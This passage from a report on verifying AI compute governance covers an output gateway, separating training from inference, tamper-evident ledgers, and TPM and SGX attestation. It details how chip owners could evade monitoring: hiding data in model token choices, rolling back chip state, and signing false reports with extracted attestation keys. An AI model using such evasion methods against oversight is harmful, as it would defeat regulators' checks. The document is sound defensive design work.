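2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing can't carry a message.
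3. It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the auditor over a separate fibre.

If either side chose the random values, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Glass splitters in the fibres give each side a copy of the light, so the owner can confirm that the auditor receives only hashes, and the auditor can confirm that the gateway follows the rules. This means the two sides don't need a processor they both trust, which would be especially valuable between rival states, since they may never agree on who should make one.

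The storage estimate assumes a data centre the size of the example fleet, with 100,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. If the gateway hashes every token separately, the auditor has to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The owner has to store 1,260 petabytes of data, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Hashing many packets together would greatly reduce the amount the auditor has to store.

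The largest remaining leak is in the models' output. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and tiny rounding differences between runs make it hard to verify which one it should have picked. The researchers estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 GPUs, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the calculations repeatable would eliminate most of this leak. By comparison, an owner who encoded messages in fake hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits a day.

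So far the gateway exists only as a design and the researchers' Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. Their 100,000-GPU example sends out about 40 gigabytes a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Faster hardware is available, since stock exchanges already use programmable network devices to record trades at up to 400 gigabits a second. The researchers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

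The gateway records only traffic that crosses the site's boundary, so it would not replace a kernel log. An owner could train a forbidden model and use it inside the same building. If the model produced a short but valuable answer, such as a chemical formula, even a very slow hidden channel could carry it out. The design also depends on inspectors preventing people from carrying disks out or installing secret transmitters. The researchers are working on a similar device that would capture the numbers chips exchange during a calculation.

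### When training contains inference

Even a perfect count of operations would not show what they were for. Reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in training language models, makes their purpose harder to determine. The model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers is ordinary inference, and it can use the same kernels used to serve customers.

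A rough calculation shows how large this share can be. For a model with N weights, generating one token takes about 2N operations. Learning from one token takes about 6N, because working backwards through the model costs twice as much as running it forwards. If the model generates k tokens for each one it learns from, the share of operations spent on generation is:

2k / (2k + 6)

Generation takes up 25% of the compute if the model trains once on every token it generates, and 73% if the developer discards seven out of eight tokens. Generation also tends to use chips less efficiently than training, because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If it were a quarter as efficient as training, it would take up 57% of the chip-days with no tokens discarded, and 91% with seven out of eight discarded.

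Developers can generate answers on some chips and update the model's weights on others. A classifier like the one Gargiulo and Kulp built, which recognises training largely by its weight updates, would probably label the generating chips as inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested a related case, in which a GPU mixed occasional training steps with many batches of inference. Their original classifier detected only 52% to 60% of this disguised training. After they trained it on other disguises, it detected 87% to 100%. Unlike those GPUs, a chip that only generates answers does no training.

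A log could still provide clues if it covered more than kernels. Chips that serve customers may keep the same weights for weeks, while chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning need new weights after every few updates. Recording a hash of the weights each time a chip loads them would reveal the difference. An auditor could also compare the number of tokens generated inside the site with the number that leave through a gateway. A large surplus would suggest that the developer was using the output internally, though possibly for something harmless, such as testing.

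The regulator also has to decide what counts as training. Ansari cites four ways to stay under a training threshold, including training a new model on an existing one's output and moving computing from training to deployment. A rule that counted only weight updates would make both easier. Counting all generation that feeds into training would be harder to evade, but the auditor would have to trace each batch of answers from the chips that produced it to the chips that trained on it. Proposals to slow AI development by limiting the share of GPU-hours spent on improving models would also have to distinguish training from other computing, and a kernel log alone wouldn't be enough to do that.

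## Making a ledger that cannot be edited unnoticed

An audit may take place months after the chips did the work, and until then someone has to keep the signed power readings and kernel summaries safe. The ledger stores them. It is append-only, which means that anyone who changes or removes an old entry leaves evidence of having done so. A chip's owner, the ledger's operator or an intruder might try to falsify it in four ways:

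| Attempt | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Alter an entry | Make a day of training look like a day of idling | A hash chain, with each entry signed by the chip |
| Delete entries | Drop the hours in which the chips trained a model | Sequence numbers and regular heartbeats |
| Restore an old state | Reset a chip to its state at noon, so that no trace of the afternoon's work remains | A hardware monotonic counter |
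| Show different versions | Give one auditor the full ledger and another an edited copy | A public log watched by independent witnesses |

### Chains, heartbeats and counters

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, much as a TPM register combines each new measurement with its previous value. If someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry and sign each one with the chip's key.

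If the owner deletes the last hundred entries in a chain, the rest still match, so the chain alone doesn't reveal the deletion. Each chip therefore sends an entry, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval, say once a minute, even when it is idle. The auditor can tell from the sequence numbers which heartbeats are missing.

An owner could get around the numbering by restoring the chip to an earlier state. Suppose the owner disconnects a server at noon, copies the chip's stored sequence number and last hash, and then trains a model on the chip until three o'clock. The owner then discards the afternoon's entries, restores the noon state and claims that the chip was switched off. New entries continue the numbering from noon, so there is no gap in the sequence.

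A monotonic counter, a number in permanent memory that the hardware can increase but never reduce, prevents this. Some chips already use a similar idea to block old firmware with known flaws. Petrie and Aarne explain that a device with rollback protection runs only firmware whose version number is higher than a stored value. Each ledger entry would include the counter's current value.

Permanent memory wears out with repeated writes, so the counter can't advance too often. If the memory survives 100,000 writes, a counter that advances every minute would last 69 days, while one that advances every hour would last 11 years. If the counter advances at every restart and after every hour of running, an owner could discard less than an hour of work each time they cut the power, and doing so repeatedly would leave a suspicious series of restarts. Nvidia's published attestation claims include no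 such counter, so adding one would take new firmware and possibly new hardware.

### A Merkle tree with eight entries

To check one entry in a chain, an auditor has to read all the entries after it. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs only a few hashes. The version here comes from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (IETF RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling.

Take eight entries and hash each one to get h₁ to h₈. Then join the hashes in pairs and hash again, until only one is left:

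- h₁₋₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise h₃₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈
- h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₋₂ ‖ h₃₋₄), and likewise h₅₋₈
- root = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

The real version puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The ledger's operator signs and publishes the root. Changing any entry would change the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For the fourth entry, the operator supplies h₃, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₈. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₄, combines it with h₃ to get h₃₋₄, combines that with h₁₋₂ to get h₁₋₄, and combines that with h₅₋₈ to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the ledger. The proof needs three hashes for eight entries, and doubling the entries adds only one more hash.

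A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the ledger had six entries, which was H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₆). The operator now supplies h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈. The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If the operator had altered the second entry since then, h₁₋₄ would be different, and no set of hashes could produce both roots.

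### Witnesses against split views

A consistency proof helps only an auditor who saw the earlier root. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, add to both correctly, and show each auditor only one of them. Laurie and colleagues concede that their design doesn't prevent this. Users could catch the operator by comparing the roots they received, a technique called gossip, but RFC 9162 leaves the details undefined.

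Independent witnesses are one way to fill the gap. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Auditors reject any root without enough witness signatures. If five of seven witnesses must sign, any two groups of five share at least three members, so the operator would need three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting roots signed. The ledger could still run with two witnesses offline. Witnesses would also detect an operator who restored an old backup and continued from there, because the new roots would not extend the ones they had signed.

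Two rival states could rely on just one witness each if every root had to be signed by both witnesses. Neither state could then create a second version of the ledger without the other's help, though either could stop the ledger by refusing to sign.

### Certificate Transparency

Websites have used ledgers of this kind for more than a decade. A website proves its identity with a certificate from one of many certificate authorities, most of which can issue certificates for any site. If an authority is careless or hacked, an impostor can get a valid certificate for someone else's site. Certificate Transparency, first set out in RFC 6962, discourages this by getting authorities to publish their certificates in Merkle-tree logs.

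When an authority submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp promising to add the certificate within a fixed period. Browsers that enforce the scheme reject certificates without such timestamps. Because the operator may also serve a root as old as that period, a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice that period before anyone can find it in the log. In a chip ledger with a one-hour deadline, a bad entry could go unseen for up to two hours.

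The logs have exposed serious mistakes. In September 2015 Google found an entry for a google.com certificate that it had not requested. The certificate came from Thawte, a brand then owned by the security company Symantec. After further lapses, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether. But the logs expose mistakes only if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's service for looking up websites. The certificates were in public logs, yet Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025.

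In 2021 a single flipped bit corrupted DigiCert's Yeti2022 log, so its entries no longer produced the root that DigiCert had signed. DigiCert couldn't correct a root it had already published, so it had to close the log to new certificates and start another. Chrome requires timestamps from at least two logs, so it can retire a faulty log without making the certificates in it useless.

Having two logs also makes it harder for an authority to collude with a log operator, if the logs are independent. The *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* shows that most authorities rely on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Sectigo is also an authority, and it uses one of its own logs and one of Google's. A chip ledger would need a similar rule requiring at least one log to have no connection to the chips' owner.

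The precedent is weakest on enforcement. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers would otherwise reject them, but an accelerator works the same whether or not its entries reach a ledger. A chip's owner also has no reason to look for its own missing entries, whereas website owners have their own reasons to look for bad certificates. A regulator would have to look for missing entries and penalize them.

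RFC 9162 officially replaced RFC 6962 in 2021, but log operators have been moving to a different successor, Static CT, which serves the tree as ordinary files that are easy to copy and cache. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, would shut down its older logs in February 2026. All of Let's Encrypt's current logs use the new design, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

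### SCITT, the general version

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), a design from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), extends the idea from certificates to any signed statement about a product. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its own admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only log, and returns a receipt, a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check offline. In a chip ledger, the issuer would be the chip, the statement would be its heartbeat, and the main rule would be to accept only statements signed with keys in the registry.

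SCITT requires the service to put its admission rules in the log too, so an auditor can check whether the service applied the rules in force at the time. An issuer can register only the hash of a statement, which would let a chip's owner keep the contents private.

The IETF published the architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026. It is a Proposed Standard, the first formal stage of an internet standard. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the receipt format. The programming interface was still awaiting publication in late July, according to the IETF working group's status page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*.

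The closest work on accelerators is a single-author draft, *Applying SCITT to Hardware, IoT Device, and Cloud Compute Resource Supply Chains* (Aoki, 2026). It suggests registering statements about device identity, firmware, repairs, transfers and attestation results, but leaves the format of each to other standards.

Aoki warns that the main danger is reading too much into a receipt. A receipt proves that someone signed and registered a statement, and the log proves that nobody has changed it since, but neither shows that the statement was true. If a chip's firmware counts only half its operations, the ledger will preserve the wrong count. The false entry may still help an auditor, because the owner can't revise it after learning which hours the auditor plans to compare with an outside meter.

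### A ledger for the example fleet

If each of the 100,000 chips sends one 200-byte summary a minute, the numbers are:

- Entries: 100,000 × 1,440 = 144 million a day, or about 1,700 a second.
- Storage: about 29 gigabytes a day, or 2.6 terabytes in 90 days.
- Inclusion proof in one day's tree: 28 hashes of 32 bytes, or about 900 bytes.
- Inclusion proof in a single tree for all 90 days: 34 hashes, or about 1,100 bytes.

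For comparison, TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary of Cloudflare data, reports that 10.94 billion certificates were logged in the first quarter of 2026, or about 120 million a day. One fleet would produce slightly more entries than all the world's certificate authorities, which spread theirs over many logs. A recent Let's Encrypt log was growing by 58,267 entries an hour, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Let's Encrypt 'Willow2027h1'*, while the fleet would add 6 million an hour. The operator would probably have to divide the chips among several trees or combine entries into batches.

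The cost looks manageable, because chip entries are small. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that one log of the new design costs about $10,000 a year to run. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency*, which criticises the new design, quotes Let's Encrypt's figure of nearly $1 million a year for its old logs, for 14 to 20 terabytes of data, but argues that the true cost should be far lower. The fleet's entries would total 10.5 terabytes a year. Even nearly $1 million a year is very little compared with the price of 100,000 accelerators.

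A 200-byte entry could contain:

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Format version and entry type | 4 | Distinguishes heartbeats from start-up and shutdown entries |
| Registry number | 8 | Identifies the chip |
| Monotonic counter | 4 | Reveals restarts and restored states |
| Sequence number | 4 | Counts entries since the counter last moved |
| Time | 8 | Matches the entry to meter readings |
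| Energy | 4 | Joules used in the past minute |
| Operations | 8 | Total from the hardware counters |
| Memory traffic | 8 | Bytes moved to and from memory |
| Link traffic | 8 | Bytes exchanged with other chips |
| Latest signed root, shortened | 16 | Shows that the chip made the entry after that root came out |
| Hash of the detailed kernel log | 32 | Lets the auditor check the full log later |
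| Hash of the chip's previous entry | 32 | Forms the chain |
| Signature | 64 | Shows which key signed the entry |

Including the latest root in each entry lets the auditor date the entry without relying entirely on the chip's clock. Otherwise, an owner could set the clock forward, have an idle chip sign tomorrow's entries today, and submit them while the chip trains a model. Each entry must be newer than the root inside it and older than the first root that covers it, so if the operator publishes roots every few minutes, the auditor can date entries that precisely.

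### Why a blockchain adds little

A blockchain is also a hash chain, but many computers keep copies of it and follow a shared rule for choosing the next batch of entries. Bitcoin's rule has to require a lot of computation because anyone can join anonymously, and because everyone must agree which payment came first if two try to spend the same coin.

A chip ledger has neither problem. The registry lists every writer, each chip signs only its own entries, and the order of entries from different chips hardly matters. The parties only have to agree that a single version exists, which the witnesses can establish by signing one root every few minutes. Bitcoin is also too slow, since it handles only about seven transactions a second and the fleet produces 1,700 entries a second.

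A blockchain could act as one more witness if the operator regularly published the ledger's root on it. An individual draft on the IETF page proposes using Bitcoin to date entries in this way. A group of states that couldn't agree on an operator might also want to run the ledger jointly, using software that keeps their copies consistent. That would protect them against one member shutting the ledger down, but wouldn't make the entries more accurate.

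### When heartbeats stop

In a fleet this large, some heartbeats will always be missing. If ordinary faults silenced each chip for 0.5% of the time, the ledger would lack 720,000 entries a day. The auditor needs rules that separate harmless gaps from suspicious ones:

| What the ledger shows | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Entries arrive late but none are missing | A network or ledger failure | Accept them and mark them late |
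| The counter or sequence number skips | Someone lost or withheld entries | Demand them; otherwise assume the chip ran at full speed |
| Silence, then a restart with no skipped numbers | The chip was off, or the owner discarded less than an hour of work | Check the rack's power meter |
| One chip stays silent for a week | A breakdown or removal | Inspect it and update the registry |
| A whole site goes silent | A power cut, or deliberate disconnection | Check the site's electricity supply the same day |

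If a single chip stops reporting, the auditor can wait a week to investigate because it can do little computation in that time. The whole fleet could complete a training run at the European threshold in less than three days, so the auditor has to investigate much sooner if a site stops reporting.

The regulator could also limit each owner's total unexplained time. An allowance of 1% would come to 90,000 chip-days per quarter. Even at peak speed, the chips could do only 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, which is below the European threshold. But an owner who used the full allowance for two consecutive quarters could exceed the threshold, so the limit should cover more than one audit period.

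A network failure need not lose any evidence, because the chip's server can store a day of its entries in 288 kilobytes and send them when the connection returns. The entries' times will be less certain, since a disconnected chip can't obtain new roots. Servers should keep copies even after sending them, in case someone steals the ledger's signing key. SCITT allows the operator to go back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts, and the chips' owners would then have to resend everything after that point.

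Operators also need to announce planned shutdowns, or they cause false alarms. In January 2026, an operator took a retiring certificate log offline, then had to restore public access to stop monitoring programs from raising alerts (Ayer and Valsorda, 2026, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). Ayer argued that browsers should list a log as retired no later than the day it shuts. Old entries also have to remain available for later audits. Google keeps copies of many closed certificate logs, but Valsorda (2025, *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs*) doubts that this can continue indefinitely and has built a prototype for moving them to the Internet Archive.

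## What trusted platform modules show

A ledger preserves every signed entry, including any that a thief signs with a stolen key. Computer makers have fitted TPMs for more than twenty years, and that history shows how such keys leak and how often anyone checks the signatures.

### From business laptops to Windows 11

IBM put an early version of the chip in its ThinkPad business laptops in 2002. For years, TPMs were mostly separate chips on the motherboards of business computers. Intel and AMD later wrote the same functions into firmware that runs on a small protected processor inside the main one. A firmware TPM costs almost nothing extra, so it spread to home computers too. Microsoft required manufacturers to include TPM 2.0 in new Windows 10 computers from July 2016, and made it a condition of Windows 11 in 2021. In January 2026, Microsoft said Windows 11 had a billion users. Even allowing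 for those who share a computer or have bypassed the requirement, hundreds of millions of machines must have a TPM, and giving every accelerator a key is a small job by comparison.

The most common use of TPMs is disk encryption. The TPM releases the disk's key only if the start-up measurements match the ones from when the owner set up the encryption, so a thief who starts a stolen laptop with altered software can't read the disk. The TPM also slows down PIN guessing. After 32 wrong PINs, Windows allows one attempt every ten minutes, so trying every six-digit PIN would take about 19 years. All of this happens inside the computer, so no outsider has to know what the measurements should be. If an update changes them, the owner can type in a recovery key.

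### The fear of "treacherous computing"

The TPM's designers also intended it for remote attestation, which alarmed people who wanted owners to control their own computers. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, a 2002 essay, the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman called the plan "treacherous computing". He argued that the computer would contain keys hidden from its owner. Software companies could use them to control which programs ran and which files opened, and could change the rules later over the internet. A manager could send a risky order in an email that disappeared after two weeks, leaving the employee with no proof of it when things went wrong.

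In a widely read FAQ, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, stressed the economic risk that a company could make its files unreadable in competitors' programs, so that customers couldn't afford to leave. exindex's *Why You Should Distrust "Trusted Computing"* quotes the cryptographer Ron Rivest, who compared trusted computing to "renting out part of your PC to people you may not trust".

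David Safford of IBM replied that the chip was meant to protect users' keys and data from malicious software, and that owners could leave it switched off. He also thought it was a poor tool for copy protection, because its designers hadn't tried to make it withstand physical attack by the owner. This reassured people who feared losing control of their computers, but it also gives good reason to doubt the TPM as a model for tracking.

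Stallman accepted much of what the defenders said about the benefits, but considered them minor compared with the loss of control. *Tied to the mast* (2014), a reply to his later principles for "loyal computers", described the question of remote attestation as "murkier" than that of machines that prevent people from installing another operating system.

For a long time the fear looked exaggerated. In 2015 Stallman added a postscript calling the TPM a "total failure" as a way for media companies to check people's software. Matthew Garrett, a firmware security developer, had explained some of the practical obstacles in *A short introduction to TPMs*. No public authority certified attestation keys, many computers had no TPM, and many TPMs had no endorsement certificate.

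Stallman reversed his verdict in 2022 because TPM 2.0 does support remote attestation, though his main example came from phones. Google's Play Integrity service checks whether a phone runs an official version of Android, and some banking apps do not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version. Supplying both the official software and the checking service probably helped Google make this work. Nvidia is in a similar position with accelerators, since it makes the chips, signs their firmware and runs a verifier.

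### Where remote attestation took hold

On PCs and servers, remote attestation was mostly used within companies and clouds. Companies use TPMs to make sure that only their own laptops can connect to the office network. According to CNAS, Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised. Keylime, an open-source attestation system that began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, can check a rented server before the customer trusts it. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes an arrangement in which the server receives the customer's operating system and disk keys only after passing the check. The customer doesn't own the machine it is checking, but the provider cooperates because it wants the business.

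Elsewhere, the main practical obstacle has been keeping the reference values up to date. Suppose a computer starts up with ten pieces of firmware and software, and five versions of each are in circulation. A verifier that looked only at the final register value would need a list of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, acceptable values. With the measurement log, it can check each piece separately and needs only 50. But for every model of computer, someone has to collect these values, add new ones with each update, and remove those for versions with known flaws.

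Verifiers often have outdated records of what a machine should look like. Administrators give Keylime "golden values", a record of the machine's known good state, as *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024) explains. When a security patch installs automatically, the machine no longer matches them. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) calls this a major problem in production systems and proposes accepting changed files if they carry a trusted signature. This worked for 99.76% of the packages in the two main collections of Alpine Linux. The problem persists in other systems. In 2025, *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, by the Red Hat engineers Sturmann and Peters, still listed update handling among the gaps that make attestation hard to use.

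*PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises experiments by Ruffin and colleagues on Keylime and the Linux feature that measures files as the computer loads them. Unexpected updates made uncompromised machines fail attestation, and the researchers also found five weaknesses that would let an attacker's changes go unnoticed.

The other obstacle is that computer owners often gain nothing by proving to a stranger what software their machines run. Attestation therefore spreads where whoever asks for it can withhold something the owner wants.

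### Game companies check their own customers

Online games are the clearest example. Xbox Wire's *Building a Trusted Gaming Future* (2025) points out that players, unlike victims of ordinary malicious software, install cheats on purpose and turn off the protections that would stop them. The game company therefore has to check a computer whose owner may be trying to deceive the company, much as a regulator would with accelerators.

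Activision introduced attestation, checked by Microsoft's servers, for ranked matches of Call of Duty. In June 2026, Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) extended the penalty for failing. In two current games, players whose computers fail are limited to a single set of matches, mostly against others who failed. In the newer Modern Warfare 4, they can't play online at all, according to Activision's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 and Secure Boot for Call of Duty*. Fortnite began requiring a TPM for all PC tournaments on 19 February 2026, according to Sims's *Fortnite escalates anti-cheat by mandating Secure Boot, TPM, and IOMMU*.

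Some honest players also fail attestation. For example, AMD firmware version 3.92.0.5 can't pass, but version 3.92.5.5 can. Some Intel versions may also need an update, and Activision refers Lenovo owners to Lenovo. According to Activision's *Report Your TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot Failed Attestation Status*, some motherboards have no suitable update, so the company collects reports from affected players and presses the manufacturers for a fix, but it can't promise one.

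Failures of this kind affect every machine with the same faulty firmware at once. In a fleet of 100,000 identical accelerators, one bad release could make every chip fail on the same day. An auditor would need a way to tell this from a site-wide attempt at evasion, and could, for example, test the release on a few chips of its own.

The requirements also exclude some players. Sims notes in *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud* that existing anti-cheat measures keep several popular games off Linux machines, and that some players may dislike having their computers contact Microsoft at every start-up. Most players still seem to accept the checks as a condition of playing.

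### Whether data centres are easier

Accelerators would avoid much of the upkeep. An operator might have three chip models with two or three approved firmware versions each, all signed by the same maker, so the list of reference values would be short. Professional staff also decide when to install updates.

The servers around the chips are less uniform than the chips themselves. Nvidia's *TPM Reference Measurements* explains that the company publishes TPM values with every release of its system software, but only for the registers that are the same on every machine. For registers that depend on a machine's configuration, a verifier might have to ask the operator, the party under suspicion, what values to expect. If the power readings pass through software on the server, operating-system updates also become a problem again.

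Updates also take time. Suppose the maker fixes a firmware flaw that lets an owner hide work, and the operator updates 5,000 chips a day to avoid interrupting its customers. Updating the whole fleet would take 20 days. An average of 50,000 chips would still have the flaw during that time, or about a million chip-days in total, enough for more than three training runs at the European threshold. For a flaw this serious, a regulator could demand a faster update or put extra meters on the chips not yet updated.

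### How TPMs have failed

Researchers have defeated TPMs in several ways, and in 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in the services that check them:

| Failure | What an attacker could get | Access and cost | Devices affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the chip (Tarnovsky, 2010) | Secrets inside the TPM | The chip, laboratory equipment and about six months to develop the attack | An Infineon TPM | None for chips already sold |
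| Weak key generation (ROCA, 2017) | Private RSA keys | Only the public key, plus at most $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing for a 2,048-bit key | Infineon TPMs and smart cards, including about 750,000 Estonian identity cards | New firmware or software, then new keys |
| Timing leaks (TPM-Fail, 2019) | Private signing keys | Software on the computer for 4 to 20 minutes, or a network connection for five hours in one test | Intel firmware TPMs and an STMicroelectronics chip | New firmware |
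| Interception of signals on the motherboard (various years) | The disk-encryption key | Brief access to the opened computer; under $10 of equipment in a 2024 demonstration | Many computers with a separate TPM | A start-up PIN, or encryption between TPM and processor |
| Electrical faults (faulTPM, 2023) | Everything the TPM stores | Two to three hours with the computer and under $200 of equipment | AMD processors of the Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations | Better protection in future products |
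| Flawed checking service (2026) | Approval of false start-up measurements | Physical access to the computer | Microsoft's attestation services | A fix from Microsoft, with some action by customers |

A flaw like ROCA would be the most dangerous kind of failure for a registry, because an attacker can work out a chip's private key from its public key, without the chip, and the registry is a list of public keys. The owner could then have ordinary computers sign reports that the accelerators were idle while they trained a model. At 2017 prices, working out the keys of the 3,200 chips needed for a 90-day run at the European threshold would have cost at most $64 million to $128 million, roughly the price of the accelerators at $30,000 each. A better mathematical method or cheaper computing would lower that cost.

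Fixing ROCA was slow because new firmware didn't strengthen the old keys. Users had to replace their keys one by one, and Estonia had to renew certificates on its identity cards. If a maker wrote similarly weak keys permanently into its accelerators' fuses, it might not be able to replace them. A registry would then need another way to recognise those chips, such as a second certificate for a newer key.

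TPM-Fail shows that an officially certified chip can still leak its key. The STMicroelectronics chip had passed an independent security evaluation, yet small differences in how long it took to sign revealed its key. Timing leaks are easier to repair than bad keys because new firmware can make every signature take the same time, though any key that leaked before the update stays compromised.

Intercepting the signals between a TPM and the processor is cheap, but it usually yields a disk key, not the TPM's own signing key. When an accelerator's root of trust is on the same die as its processor, there are no exposed wires between them to tap. Separate security chips, such as those in Nvidia's switch trays, need more care because an owner who interferes with the signals could also get a chip to sign false measurements.

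The faulTPM attack extracted everything in the TPM, including keys that should never leave it. AMD's reply, reported in Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit*, treats physical attacks as mostly outside what a processor's security has to withstand. That is reasonable for a laptop but would be disastrous for tracking. If accelerators were equally weak, extracting the keys of 3,200 chips at three hours each would take 9,600 hours, which is about five years for one technician or six months for ten. At that rate, needing physical access to every chip isn't much of a barrier to someone who owns the building. Accelerators have different hardware, though, so they may be harder to attack.

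The 2026 flaw affected Microsoft's services rather than the TPM. PCGamesN's *Activision shuts down claims that Call of Duty's upgraded anti-cheat can be bypassed* reports a researcher's claim that the service had accepted measurements controlled by an attacker. Activision replied that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, though the Microsoft Security Response Center's notice on CVE-2026-45642 states that customers have to take action. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45642* (2026) lists the severity as low, at 3.9 out of 10. The score is low partly because an attacker needs physical access and high privileges on the machine. A data-centre owner has both, so a regulator couldn't use the standard scores to decide which flaws are urgent.

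A less certain report concerns another flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-6726. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the flaw can make a key held outside a TPM look as though a TPM protects it. If so, someone could enrol a software key as a hardware one, which the encrypted challenge at registration is supposed to prevent.

### When the owner is the attacker

Most of these attacks matter less to ordinary TPM users than the table suggests. The TPM chiefly protects owners from thieves and malicious software, and a thief usually has one laptop, limited time and no second chance if the chip breaks. An owner trying to evade tracking of 100,000 accelerators could ruin fifty of them while practising, and could afford a laboratory. CNAS similarly notes that commercial security hardware in general isn't usually designed to resist well-funded attackers with physical access to the device.

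Seals and random inspections would do more to secure an accelerator than a laptop, because a laptop thief may not care about visible damage. The fifty ruined chips would also have to appear in the registry as scrapped, and an inspector could ask to see the remains.

Garrett (2026), in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable*, concludes that attestation works poorly wherever the verifier can't tie a particular TPM to a particular machine, which is "basically everywhere except enterprises". A company knows which TPM belongs in which laptop because it bought them. A registry could give a regulator the same knowledge about accelerators, if someone trustworthy recorded each chip's key before the owner took possession. But a company is mostly guarding its own laptops against outsiders, whereas the regulator would still face an owner who, like a game cheat, wants to fool the verifier, and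 who has far more money.

Garrett adds that a game company can ban a TPM it has linked to cheating, so the cheater has to buy another, which is cheap. Banning an accelerator could deter a data-centre owner much more, because a replacement costs tens of thousands of dollars, but the ban would have to stop the chip from working or deprive the owner of something else of value.

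## What Intel SGX shows about extracted keys

With SGX, as with accelerator tracking, the machine's owner is the suspected attacker. Researchers have repeatedly extracted SGX attestation keys since 2018, so SGX's history is good evidence of what a thief can do with such a key and how hard it is to recover from the theft.

### What SGX promised

SGX runs each program in an isolated area of memory called an enclave. Its security depends on the processor, the processor's microcode (low-level instructions that Intel can update) and a few helper enclaves that Intel wrote and signed, but not on the operating system.

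Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2022 study better known as SGX.Fail, describe how an enclave proves itself to a remote service:

1. The processor hashes the enclave's starting code and data, and puts the hash in a report.
2. Intel's Quoting Enclave, on the same machine, turns the report into a quote and signs it with the machine's attestation key.
3. The service gets the quote verified. If the hash belongs to the expected program, the service sends the enclave its secrets, such as a decryption key.

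In the original version of SGX attestation, each processor got its attestation key from an Intel server during set-up, and services sent quotes to Intel for verification. In the newer version for servers, each processor has a provisioning key that Intel certifies. An Intel enclave uses this key to certify the attestation key, which then signs quotes. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for protecting a whole virtual machine, relies on the same provisioning key.

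### Imitating an enclave

Anyone who has the attestation key can put the expected hash in a quote and sign it, whatever program is running. Van Schaik and colleagues built an emulator that used stolen keys to run SGX programs on almost any processor, including ones from AMD and Apple. In one attack, they replaced the Quoting Enclave with a Python script.

The researchers tested this on two products. PowerDVD, a program for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, kept the discs' decryption keys in an enclave. The program accepted computers with known, unpatched flaws, presumably because few customers would update their firmware just to watch a film. The researchers extracted the attestation key from one such computer and used it to get the disc keys, which let them play the films on any hardware.

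The other product was Secret Network, a blockchain with private transactions, worth about $150 million at the time. Each server in the network had the same master secret in its enclave. The researchers joined with one vulnerable server and extracted the secret, which could decrypt every user's balance and history. They tried it only on their own transactions. Changing the secret would protect future transactions but not past ones.

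In both cases, the service gave many machines the same secret, so breaking one machine was enough to expose it. In a chip ledger, each accelerator signs with its own key, so someone who steals one key can falsify only that chip's record.

Keysight (2025) notes that a leaked SGX key compromises only one processor's identity, but a verifier can't tell that a thief used it. The damage stays limited to that identity only if the verifier checks which key signed each quote. If the verifier accepts quotes from any genuine processor, a thief can use one stolen key to sign quotes for any number of machines.

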